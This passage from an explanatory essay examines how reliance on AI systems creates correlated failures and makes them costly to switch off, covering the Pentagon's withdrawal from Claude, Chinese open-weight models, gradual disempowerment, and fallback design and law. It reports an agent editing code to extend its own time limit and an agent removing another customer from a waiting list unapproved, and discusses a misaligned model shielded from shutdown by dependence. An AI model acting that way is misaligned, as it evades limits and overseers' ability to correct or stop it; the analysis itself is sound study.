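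These figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much excess agreement researchers find depends heavily on how much agreement they expect from independent models. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability, even if none has spoken to the others. In a multiple-choice test, one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, so independent candidates would agree more than a third of the time when both are wrong. But if a hospital wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, two models that fail on the same difficult cases are a poor check on each other, even if they share no parts.

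Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of this gap may reflect applicants who were unsuited to the job rather than errors by the models. A person wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, but this does not help if the other employers' models make the same mistake.

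ChatGPT outages provide some evidence that shared judgements affect a real market. In one study, private investors' opinions about individual stocks, inferred from trading volumes, diverged more when ChatGPT was down. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1 per cent during outages, and market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 per cent. A general fall might only mean that people traded less, but the larger fall in market-wide volatility suggests that ChatGPT had been moving investors in the same direction. The study had no data from investors' conversations with ChatGPT or their individual trading accounts, so this effect was not observed directly.

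Shared advice may still be good. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI made stock prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. Cheng told Lee that this benefit might not last if everybody used AI tools. He thinks fears that one tool's outage would shut down the market are unwarranted, because large institutions use several, but he accepts that all of them can mislead people.

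### Frontier AI in critical infrastructure

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) review the security of the most capable general-purpose AI systems in essential services such as electricity, water and health care. They argue that a flaw in, or attack on, one model, code library or update channel could affect many otherwise unrelated operators. In one of their scenarios, an attacker alters a document that an electricity operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a busy operator accepts it. This strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the repair.

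They distinguish such failures from physical ones partly by speed. A fault that spreads through power lines over several hours gives people time to respond, but a fault that spreads through connected software might not. They also warn that automatic protection can make a disturbance worse, as AWS's health checks did without any AI.

The evidence for these failures is thin. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 deal with what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and only 23 with how failures spread between systems. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often systems have failed. Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on spreading as sparse and the new routes by which failures could spread as plausible. The CrowdStrike and AWS outages are better evidence that a shared component can stop many organisations at once than anything observed so far with AI in a power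 grid.

### Fewer failures or larger ones

Central providers may still be the safer choice. They can employ specialists around the clock and spread equipment over several sites, which a small hospital can't afford, and every customer benefits when they repair a fault. A hospital that loses its own server may also never find out why it failed, whereas AWS publishes an account of each major failure.

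After the AWS outage, engineers discussed using several regions or leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). But a customer who was cut off for the full fourteen and a half hours, and had no other outage that year, still had service 99.8 per cent of the time. A hospital that replaced AWS with its own server would have to exceed that figure to be more reliable. The case for relying on AI services is weaker. Notebookcheck reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent, which would mean about 32 and 53 hours of downtime over a full year. OpenAI's service for other companies was available 99.94 per cent of the time, which would mean about 5 hours of downtime a year.

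The harm from a shared failure depends on how damage grows with the number of systems down at once. Suppose the ten hospitals replace their own systems, each down on 1 per cent of days, with a central service that is down on 0.2 per cent. They lose 7.3 hospital-days a year instead of 36.5, but all ten lose their systems together about one day every 16 months. If a day without the system does the same damage to a hospital however many others are affected, the central service cuts the total damage by four-fifths. Because the central service fails one-fifth as often, it becomes the worse choice only if each hospital suffers more than five times as much damage when all ten are down as when it alone is down.

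The damage is unlikely to grow that much for appointment letters, since patients can wait a day. It might for emergency care, because ambulances turned away by one hospital can normally go to another, and a joint failure may remove that option. A hospital choosing a system will notice that the central service fails less often, but much of the extra damage from a joint failure falls on neighbouring hospitals and their patients. It may therefore choose the central service even where the region would be safer without it.

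## When a system becomes too costly to switch off

A hospital that has joined a central service can usually leave it, at some loss. Some writers fear that the losses from giving up AI systems will grow until no hospital, company or government is willing to accept them. People would then have lost control of the systems even though no one had taken it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument can be set out in steps:

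1. Organisations hand functions to AI systems because it pays.
2. Competitors that hold back lose ground, so they have to follow.
3. Once nearly everyone has delegated a function, other ways of performing it disappear, along with the people who knew how.
4. Interrupting the systems then does more harm than people will accept.
5. A right to stop a system has no force if nobody can afford to use it.

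The conclusion is that people collectively lose control of the functions they delegated, even though they keep the legal right to stop the systems. None of the premises requires a machine to resist its users or an organisation to act foolishly.

Whether the premises hold depends on the function. The second premise is most plausible where organisations compete directly. A law firm that charges twice as much as its rivals will lose clients, but a public hospital loses few patients by keeping a manual routine. The third premise requires that almost everyone has lost the expertise. The accounting firm that forgot how to handle fixed assets recovered because consultants, tax law and old records still existed.

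A company that can't stop using an agent because rivals would take its customers might accept a law that made every company stop. The law would remove the competitive loss, but customers could no longer turn to a rival that was still running, much as patients have nowhere else to go when every hospital's systems fail at once.

### What withdrawal costs

The fourth premise depends on the cost of withdrawal, which has four parts. The organisation loses output until something else does the work, and other people may come to harm during the same gap. It must also retrain its staff and pay for a replacement, including the work of finding every place where it used the old system. If the gap lasts T days, the total is

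W = T × (lost output per day + harm per day) + retraining + replacement

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an agent to sort referrals. Each day without it costs the group $20,000 in lost work and does $30,000 worth of harm to patients who wait longer. Retraining costs $500,000 and a replacement $1 million. If clerks can take over after three days, withdrawal costs $1.65 million. If nobody remembers how to sort referrals by hand and a replacement takes 180 days, withdrawal costs $10.5 million.

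Suppose the agent has a fault that will do $3 million of harm before its supplier repairs it. The hospitals with clerks should switch it off, but those without would do more harm by switching it off than by leaving it on. As people depend more on a system, switching it off costs more, so they put up with larger faults before acting.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense found out in 2026 how hard it is to withdraw a widely used AI model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to lift all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

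In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a defence contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, saw a possible threat to the military's access. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael worried a built-in safeguard might make the model refuse a request in the middle of the next operation. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, and Michael said the department's leaders were shocked to realise they had no alternative.

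On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to phase them out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude in the war. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, more than a month after the deadline, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

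Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Most of the work involved the software and habits that had developed around the old model. The table combines that account with Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials and contractors.

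| Part of the cost | What it involved at the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Lost output | Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers lost a widely used programming tool |
| Retraining | Users knew from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check, and had to learn another model's weaknesses |
| Replacement | Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, and new systems needed security certification |
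| Harm during the gap | Unknown, because the military kept using Claude while it arranged replacements |

Retraining may also carry a hidden danger. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished the whole withdrawal in just over seven months, which *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls a fast-tracked migration. The withdrawal was evidently slow and unpopular, but it was possible even during a war.

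The case gives the fourth premise less support than it seems to. For seven months, the military relied on a product that its leaders had officially called a risk to national security. It may have been unable to stop sooner, or its leaders may never have believed in the risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California leaned towards the second explanation when it ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, noting that the department kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately after blacklisting it.

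Some evidence supports the fifth premise, that the right to stop loses its force. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were delaying because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle. Their resistance delayed an order from the president but didn't defeat it. They might also have moved faster if someone had shown that Claude was dangerous, since many of them regarded the quarrel as political.

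The Pentagon gave up one supplier's model but kept using AI models. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said on the podcast where he described the dispute that he wanted all of them because he needed redundancy. Having several suppliers protects the military if one refuses to serve it, but offers less protection if all the models make the same mistake. The Pentagon's experience also does not show how it would manage without AI models.

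### What a supplier can still influence

The main question in the legal dispute was how much power a supplier keeps over a model after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to the models it had supplied for national security work. The company could not directly see how the military used them, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two remaining restrictions, which were contractual promises.

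On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while under the law in the Washington case, training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, even if the supplier meant well.

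The rulings draw attention to Anthropic's influence over a model during training and after the military has it. Anthropic could do nothing to the model once the military had it, but it had already shaped the model's behaviour in training. Disconnecting a model from its maker's network doesn't undo that training. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The agency could see those refusals, but slightly slanted advice would be much harder to detect, whichever company had trained the model.

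### Chinese models in American companies

A second dispute concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen had investigated Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

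Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60 per cent of the American requests that passed through OpenRouter, which directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. At the largest price difference, a company that spends $100,000 a year on Chinese models would pay $3 million a year for the same number of tokens from American ones. This comparison leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, whose costs the committees did not assess.

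The chairmen compare these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. In their foreword, the chairmen write that removing such technology generally takes years and costs taxpayers billions.

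Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the same warning about AI models. But the foreword's estimate for replacing AI models is "months of work". The two figures are compatible if a company needs months to replace the model in one product and the country needs years to find and replace every copy. Companies can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This can make models harder to find than radio masts, though replacing them doesn't require physical work on a mast.

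Open-weight models also create an unusual dependence, because a supplier can't take back a copy that a customer has already downloaded. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies' existing copies would keep working but fall behind newer models. A company whose rivals had something better would be hurt, but it would have time to find a replacement, which a sudden outage wouldn't allow.

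Some companies adopt Chinese models partly to avoid depending on a few American suppliers. The chairmen acknowledged this motive in a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in a July press release. A company that keeps a downloaded model as a backup may become less dependent overall, even if Congress objects to the model's Chinese origin.

Anysphere told the committees only that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It had built its own programming model, Composer 2, on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anysphere has an advantage in switching that few companies share, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models.

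The chairmen want Congress to support American open-weight models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work, so they have reason to stress the danger of waiting. Uren finds their security case vague because any country's models may have hidden faults. The chairmen's evidence on price is stronger, and price alone could make companies reluctant to switch.

### Gradual disempowerment and enfeeblement

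Both disputes concern dependence on particular suppliers, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that even incremental progress in AI could gradually erode human influence over the main systems of society and end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They generalise from earlier studies of AI's influence on individual systems. In their view, existing trends and incentives could produce this outcome without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. They think preventing it would take more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society.

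*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises one way this could happen. Economies, states and cultures need people's labour, thought and consent, which gives ordinary people some power over them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI can replace what people contribute, these checks may weaken. For instance, a strike puts little pressure on an employer whose software can do the strikers' jobs.

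The five premises concern people's need for machines. Here, institutions also stop needing people. A society could suffer either change without the other. People might rely on AI for medicine and transport while employers still badly needed workers, so those workers would keep their bargaining power.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) focuses on the decline of individual autonomy. Krook expects a tipping point at which it no longer makes sense to rely on people for decisions, creative work, social care or even leadership. People would then lose skills such as critical thinking, which Krook does not regard as innate or immutable. Krook thinks the greatest danger is that people become more like machines.

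Krook calls the decline irrevocable, which is the hardest part to support. In the models of skill loss, people can become trapped while a better AI remains available, but they can relearn once it is gone. Permanent loss would require more, such as losing both everyone who could teach the skill and the records from which people could relearn it.

Other writers on AI risk speak of enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much that they lose the ability, and perhaps the wish, to manage their own affairs. This differs from disempowerment, which is a loss of influence. A highly skilled profession can be disempowered if nobody consults it any more. An heir who can't read a balance sheet may be enfeebled but still powerful, as long as the accountants follow instructions. That power is fragile, though, because the heir may not notice if the accountants stop following instructions.

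Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it, though people might still be alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not meet this standard if people can still make effective decisions, replace the systems and change the institutions that use them. Neither supplier dispute comes close to meeting the standard.

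Another criticism concerns timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But a war, a chip shortage or a financial crash could stop the process while many people still had the skills to take functions back. A slow process also gives voters and governments time to object, though they may not use it if every step brings cheaper services.

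### Dependence in a sudden takeover

Gradual disempowerment does not require the sudden takeover described in older accounts of AI catastrophe, and there might never be a day on which people could say they had lost control. Gradual and sudden dangers can still combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Dependence could weaken resilience in this way by making people hesitate to shut down a system that shows signs of misalignment, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

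Suppose engineers suspect that a widely used model is misaligned. They think it has a probability p of doing damage worth H if it keeps running, and that shutting it down would prevent the damage at a cost of W. Shutting it down is worthwhile on average when p × H is greater than W, that is, when p is greater than W/H. The table assumes that H is $1 trillion.

| Cost of shutting the model down | Probability of disaster at which shutdown becomes worthwhile |
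|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 2% |
| $200 billion | 20% |

Engineers can justify stopping a model on a faint suspicion if few people rely on it, but they need much stronger evidence if hospitals, banks and power companies all do. A misaligned model may be doing damage while they collect that evidence. It doesn't have to disable its off switch to keep running, because its users' dependence on it already protects it from being shut down.

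False alarms make it harder to decide on a shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown that costs $200 million is embarrassing, but one that costs $200 billion may end the careers of everyone involved. After one or two such mistakes, officials might wait for near certainty before ordering another.

The calculation is less useful if the possible damage includes human extinction, because no sum of money represents that loss and almost any probability of it would, in theory, justify a shutdown. But governments may well give more weight to the certainty of a blackout than to the possibility of a disaster.

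Replacing the supplier, as the Pentagon did, works in an emergency only if the replacement doesn't have the same flaw. If developers trained several models by similar methods, evidence of misalignment in one would be a reason to suspect the others, and users would then have to do without any of them for a while.

### What experts expect

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about these and other risks in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, first assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

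They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new precautions were taken. With precautions, that number fell to five, though they still gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance. The table shows three risks relevant to the argument from dependence.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
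| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

Competition also tied for the highest average severity of any risk, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. That gives some support to the second premise, although the question was more about developers and states racing each other than about ordinary companies adopting AI. The experts considered national security among the most vulnerable sectors.

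The experts were less worried about dependence itself. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. A scale based largely on deaths, money and damage to institutions may measure a slow loss of competence poorly, and five years may be too short for the worst effects of that loss to appear.

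These percentages are forecasts of a catastrophe, which could mean either more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. They are not forecasts that humanity will lose control. A long failure of a shared service might qualify even if everyone returned to normal afterwards. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, including one that required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

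Saeri and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that covers threats from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. The report's coverage of loss of control shows that researchers take it seriously, but not how likely it is.

### Electricity, rival suppliers and mutual need

Most people couldn't give up electricity for a month, yet nobody thinks electricity rules them. This is an objection to the fifth premise, because people can control something even when they have no practical way to stop it. A partial answer is that electricity makes no decisions, whereas an agent that sorts referrals decides which patients wait. But engineers can repair one power line while the rest of the grid keeps running, and a hospital might similarly correct its agent's rules without switching it off. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people can't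 correct the system while it is running. That is more likely to be true of a learned model whose reasoning nobody can follow than of a grid that engineers understand.

The record of markets and states counts against the third premise, that alternatives disappear. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and Congress paid to remove Huawei's equipment after years of delay. Competition creates alternatives as well as pressure to delegate, which is good reason to doubt that any one AI company will become impossible to replace. It is weaker evidence that people could return to working without AI, because rival suppliers have no incentive to preserve manual skills.

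Suppliers need their customers too. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the California court's account of the facts includes a section on how the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. A customer that can ruin its supplier has some power over it, even if leaving would hurt the customer. This also counts against the fifth premise, because a threat to stop can influence a supplier who fears it, even if no one carries it out. But a small clinic has no such power over a company with millions of customers, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions would eventually need people much less than people needed them.

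Delegation may also give people more choices than it takes away. A shopkeeper who can't afford a lawyer or a programmer might use agents to draft a contract and build an online shop. If control means being able to set goals and achieve them reliably, as Chin and colleagues propose, the shopkeeper has gained some control. On this objection, the third premise is flawed because it covers the alternatives that disappear but not the new ones. The objection is especially strong for people who never had the expertise, since they have no skill to lose or old routine to abandon. But the shopkeeper keeps these choices only while the agents remain available on acceptable terms, and a shop built around the agents may be unable to open without them.

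## Designing and deploying systems that people can still do without

How hard it is to switch a system off depends largely on choices that designers and buyers make before anyone relies on it. A hospital that can drop its referral agent in three days can do so because it chose to keep paying clerks who know the work.

The first decision is whether to use AI at all. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water works. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries, and they advise operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before using AI, since AI usually makes the whole system more complex.

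### Limits and reversible actions

Designers can contain the harm from poor supervision by limiting what a component may do, as long as the component can't change the limit. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit would have been much harder to evade if it had been in separate software that the agent had no permission to edit. In a water works, a pump that physically can't deliver a dangerous dose of chlorine gives similar protection, whatever the AI requests.

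The limits on AI should depend on the task. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends letting AI decide alone on low-risk tasks, make proposals under supervision on moderate-risk ones, and only support people on high-risk ones such as robotic surgery. But some high-risk tasks leave no time for a person to decide. For example, a power grid may need rebalancing within milliseconds to stop one failure from causing others.

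In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider both speed and risk in arguing for "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and transport. Software would balance the grid by itself within fixed safety limits. It would also predict which equipment needs maintenance, while a person watched and could override it. Restoring service after a blackout would require a person's approval, because a mistake could injure people or damage equipment. In a crisis such as a large cyberattack, people would set the goals and limits.

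Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI can cope with variation that resembles its training data, but a crisis may resemble nothing in that data. Essential services also depend on one another, so a wrong decision about electricity can disrupt hospitals and telephones. They accept that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, and call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. They have not tested their scheme. Changing from one arrangement to another in the middle of a crisis also means people must take over, with all the difficulties that drivers and pilots have when they take over from automation.

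Limits on an agent can block actions that would have helped. Making actions reversible has less of a drawback, because the agent can act and somebody can still correct it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. If the booking service had delayed the removal for an hour and notified both customers, either could have objected.

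The same agency and its foreign partners published guidance on agents in May 2026. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency, according to an excerpt from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The loss of efficiency may be small, because very few of the actions in Anthropic's survey of its customers' agents seemed irreversible. Designers could delay the irreversible actions and let the rest go ahead, although some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, have no reversible version.

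### A reduced mode and replaceable parts

A waterworks has to keep supplying water when its AI fails. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It also tells operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they stop using it. With an agreed threshold, a shift supervisor is less likely to hesitate to switch the AI off, because they don't have to defend the decision as a personal judgement.

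The reduced mode needs testing under the conditions that would trigger it. A test in which hundreds of Waymo's cars requested remote help at once might have exposed the backlog that stalled them in the San Francisco blackout. Keeping a reduced mode also means maintaining the older controllers, stocking their spare parts and retaining people who understand them, which may cancel some of the savings that justified the AI.

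Replaceable parts reduce dependence on a supplier. CISA advises buyers to negotiate contracts that give them details of the AI in a product and let them decide when to disable it. A hospital with such a contract would know whose model was processing its referral letters. Buyers should also ask where the models run and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

Components that only give advice are easier to remove than those that control equipment. CISA gives the fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, meant to cut downtime by a quarter. If the operator switches it off, the generator keeps running and engineers can return to servicing it at fixed intervals, though they lose any reduction in downtime.

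Much of the work of replacing a language model, as the Pentagon found, is changing the software and habits built around it. A company can prepare by keeping its own test cases and running them on a second model every few months. This takes staff time, and the company may have to avoid features that only its preferred model offers.

### What the supervisor sees and when the system waits

Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor can intervene usefully only by knowing enough about the system, seeing what it is doing and having real control over it. They recommend that builders let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps and reasons behind it. They also recommend explaining what each setting does, so that users can steer the agent before it starts, and adapting the display to the user. An expert working on a high-stakes task may need the full record, while a novice may do better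 with alerts and a short summary.

These recommendations come from fieldwork and interviews, not from trials of such displays. Selective displays are also risky, because whoever decides what to leave out determines what the supervisor may miss. Independent evidence offers some protection. CISA suggests training operators to check an AI's output against other sensors, such as vibration or temperature gauges, and against their own senses. For example, an operator may be able to feel that a pump is shaking without relying on the AI.

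Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses to stop people approving actions by reflex. Users might have to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see it at all. At an important decision, the program might prompt them to say what evidence would change their mind, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. At other points, the agent would finish a unit of work before presenting it for review, and software would check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

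Fewer, longer pauses for human review make better use of people's attention. In half an hour, a reviewer can look at 180 requests for ten seconds each or at ten for three minutes each. Claude Code's users also seem to give their attention more readily to plans than to single actions. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a developer who adds pauses may lose customers to one who doesn't.

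### Release in stages

A gradual release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without one. CISA recommends testing AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems that include actual hardware, and only then in live operation. The official summary of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance from May 2026, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and only for low-risk tasks. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency has also advised those who use agents for cyber defence to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve.

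Releasing a system in stages can itself make people dependent on it. Suppose a hospital gives its referral agent more autonomy every three months, as long as it makes few mistakes. After a year the agent has passed every test, but the clerks have sorted no letters and two of them have left. At each stage, the hospital should also test whether the clerks can still do the work. These tests slow the release, so patients may wait longer for any benefit.

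The organisation should settle some matters before the first stage. Passi and Singh want buyers to insist on access to incident records and the right to an independent assessment. Buyers should also name the people who may halt an agent or cancel its passwords, and give them the time and training to do it. Individual users need clear controls, their teams need a way to raise concerns with managers, and the organisation needs its own audits. Vendors seldom count the working hours this takes in their sales material for agents.

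### Keeping people in practice

To prevent deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Some suggest alternating between assisted and unassisted work. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much practice most jobs need, and Park and colleagues' simulation of a 20 per cent rule can't establish the amount. For beginners, a tool that gives hints may be enough, as it seems to have been for the Turkish pupils.

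Aviation has gone further than most industries in preserving people's ability to work without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, binding rules have required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly manually without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

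Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real. But they are expensive, and instructors can rehearse only failures that somebody has thought of. Pilots who know that a fault is coming are also less surprised than they would be on a real flight.

Rotation deals with tiredness more than with lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving supervisors between tasks, enforcing breaks and sharing long jobs among several people. At each handover, an employer would have to pay the next supervisor to come in early, as the operators Bainbridge described did.

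Organisations can also measure whether supervisors are still paying attention. They can plant known errors in an agent's output, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and give a supervisor who misses them a break or more training. They can also watch for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge people's performance. Supervisors might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

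A person supervising an agent should not be worse off for refusing its request. Mitchell and colleagues propose having an agent's work checked by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For the shop's checkout page, a second programmer with no deadline would review the risky changes, which isn't possible in a one-person business.

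### Switching the system off on purpose

A drill tests the people, equipment and procedures together. Governments have begun to recommend such drills for essential services, mainly because they fear cyberattacks. Under its CI Fortify initiative, CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation from other networks "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. An operator that relies on AI in a distant data centre would have to manage without it for that long. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell, notes that CISA recommends practising the change to manual operation in exercises and drills as well as writing plans.

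Under the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to isolation (2026), an operator prepares by first identifying the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service, and how much of that service its most important customers need. It then maps every connection to those systems and writes a plan for cutting the connections in steps. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity company first blocks remote workers, then disconnects its office network, then its less important links to other companies' equipment, and finally everything else.

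The agency recommends periodically isolating all vital systems at once, because testing one system alone may not reveal its dependence on the others. For example, a control system might rely on the office network for the time or for checking passwords. The operator should also keep a printed copy of the plan. In a real crisis, the operator will have to compete with other operators for engineers, fuel and spare parts.

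Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who carry data in on memory sticks may also bring in malicious software. The first full drill may interrupt the service. That is a reason to hold it at a quiet time, with the normal system ready to take over again, rather than skip it, because an operator who cannot run a drill safely is unlikely to do better in an emergency.

### What the law requires

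The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state". The article doesn't require a hospital, for example, to show that it can treat its patients after the halt. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

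The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

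The amendment also exempts older designs from the new requirements. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a medical device in July 2028, it can keep selling that model in 2029 without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Another change narrows the definition of a safety function. The maker must intend the AI to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so AI meant only to automate a task or improve efficiency does not qualify. People may still come to depend on a component that its maker intended only as a convenience.

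European financial law comes closer to requiring a fallback. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (European Union, 2022), covers the contracts that banks, insurers and similar firms have with technology suppliers. Firms must be able to leave a contract without disrupting their business or harming clients. They must also identify alternatives and document, test and periodically review their exit plans. A related technical standard requires a plan for each contract and realistic scenarios, including long service interruptions, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026).

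Firms may not be meeting this requirement. Orbiq reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit plans that were too generic and had not been tested. Orbiq offers a template for such plans, so it has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. An exit plan can also consist of switching to another supplier's AI, so a firm may comply with the law even if its staff forget how to do the work.

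| Rule or guidance | Fallback | Binding? | Who checks that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker or an outside assessor checks the design, but the article requires no trial without the system |
| CISA on AI in operational technology | Conventional automation or manual control | No | The operator |
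| CI Fortify | Weeks or months of isolated operation | No | The operator, with some help from CISA |
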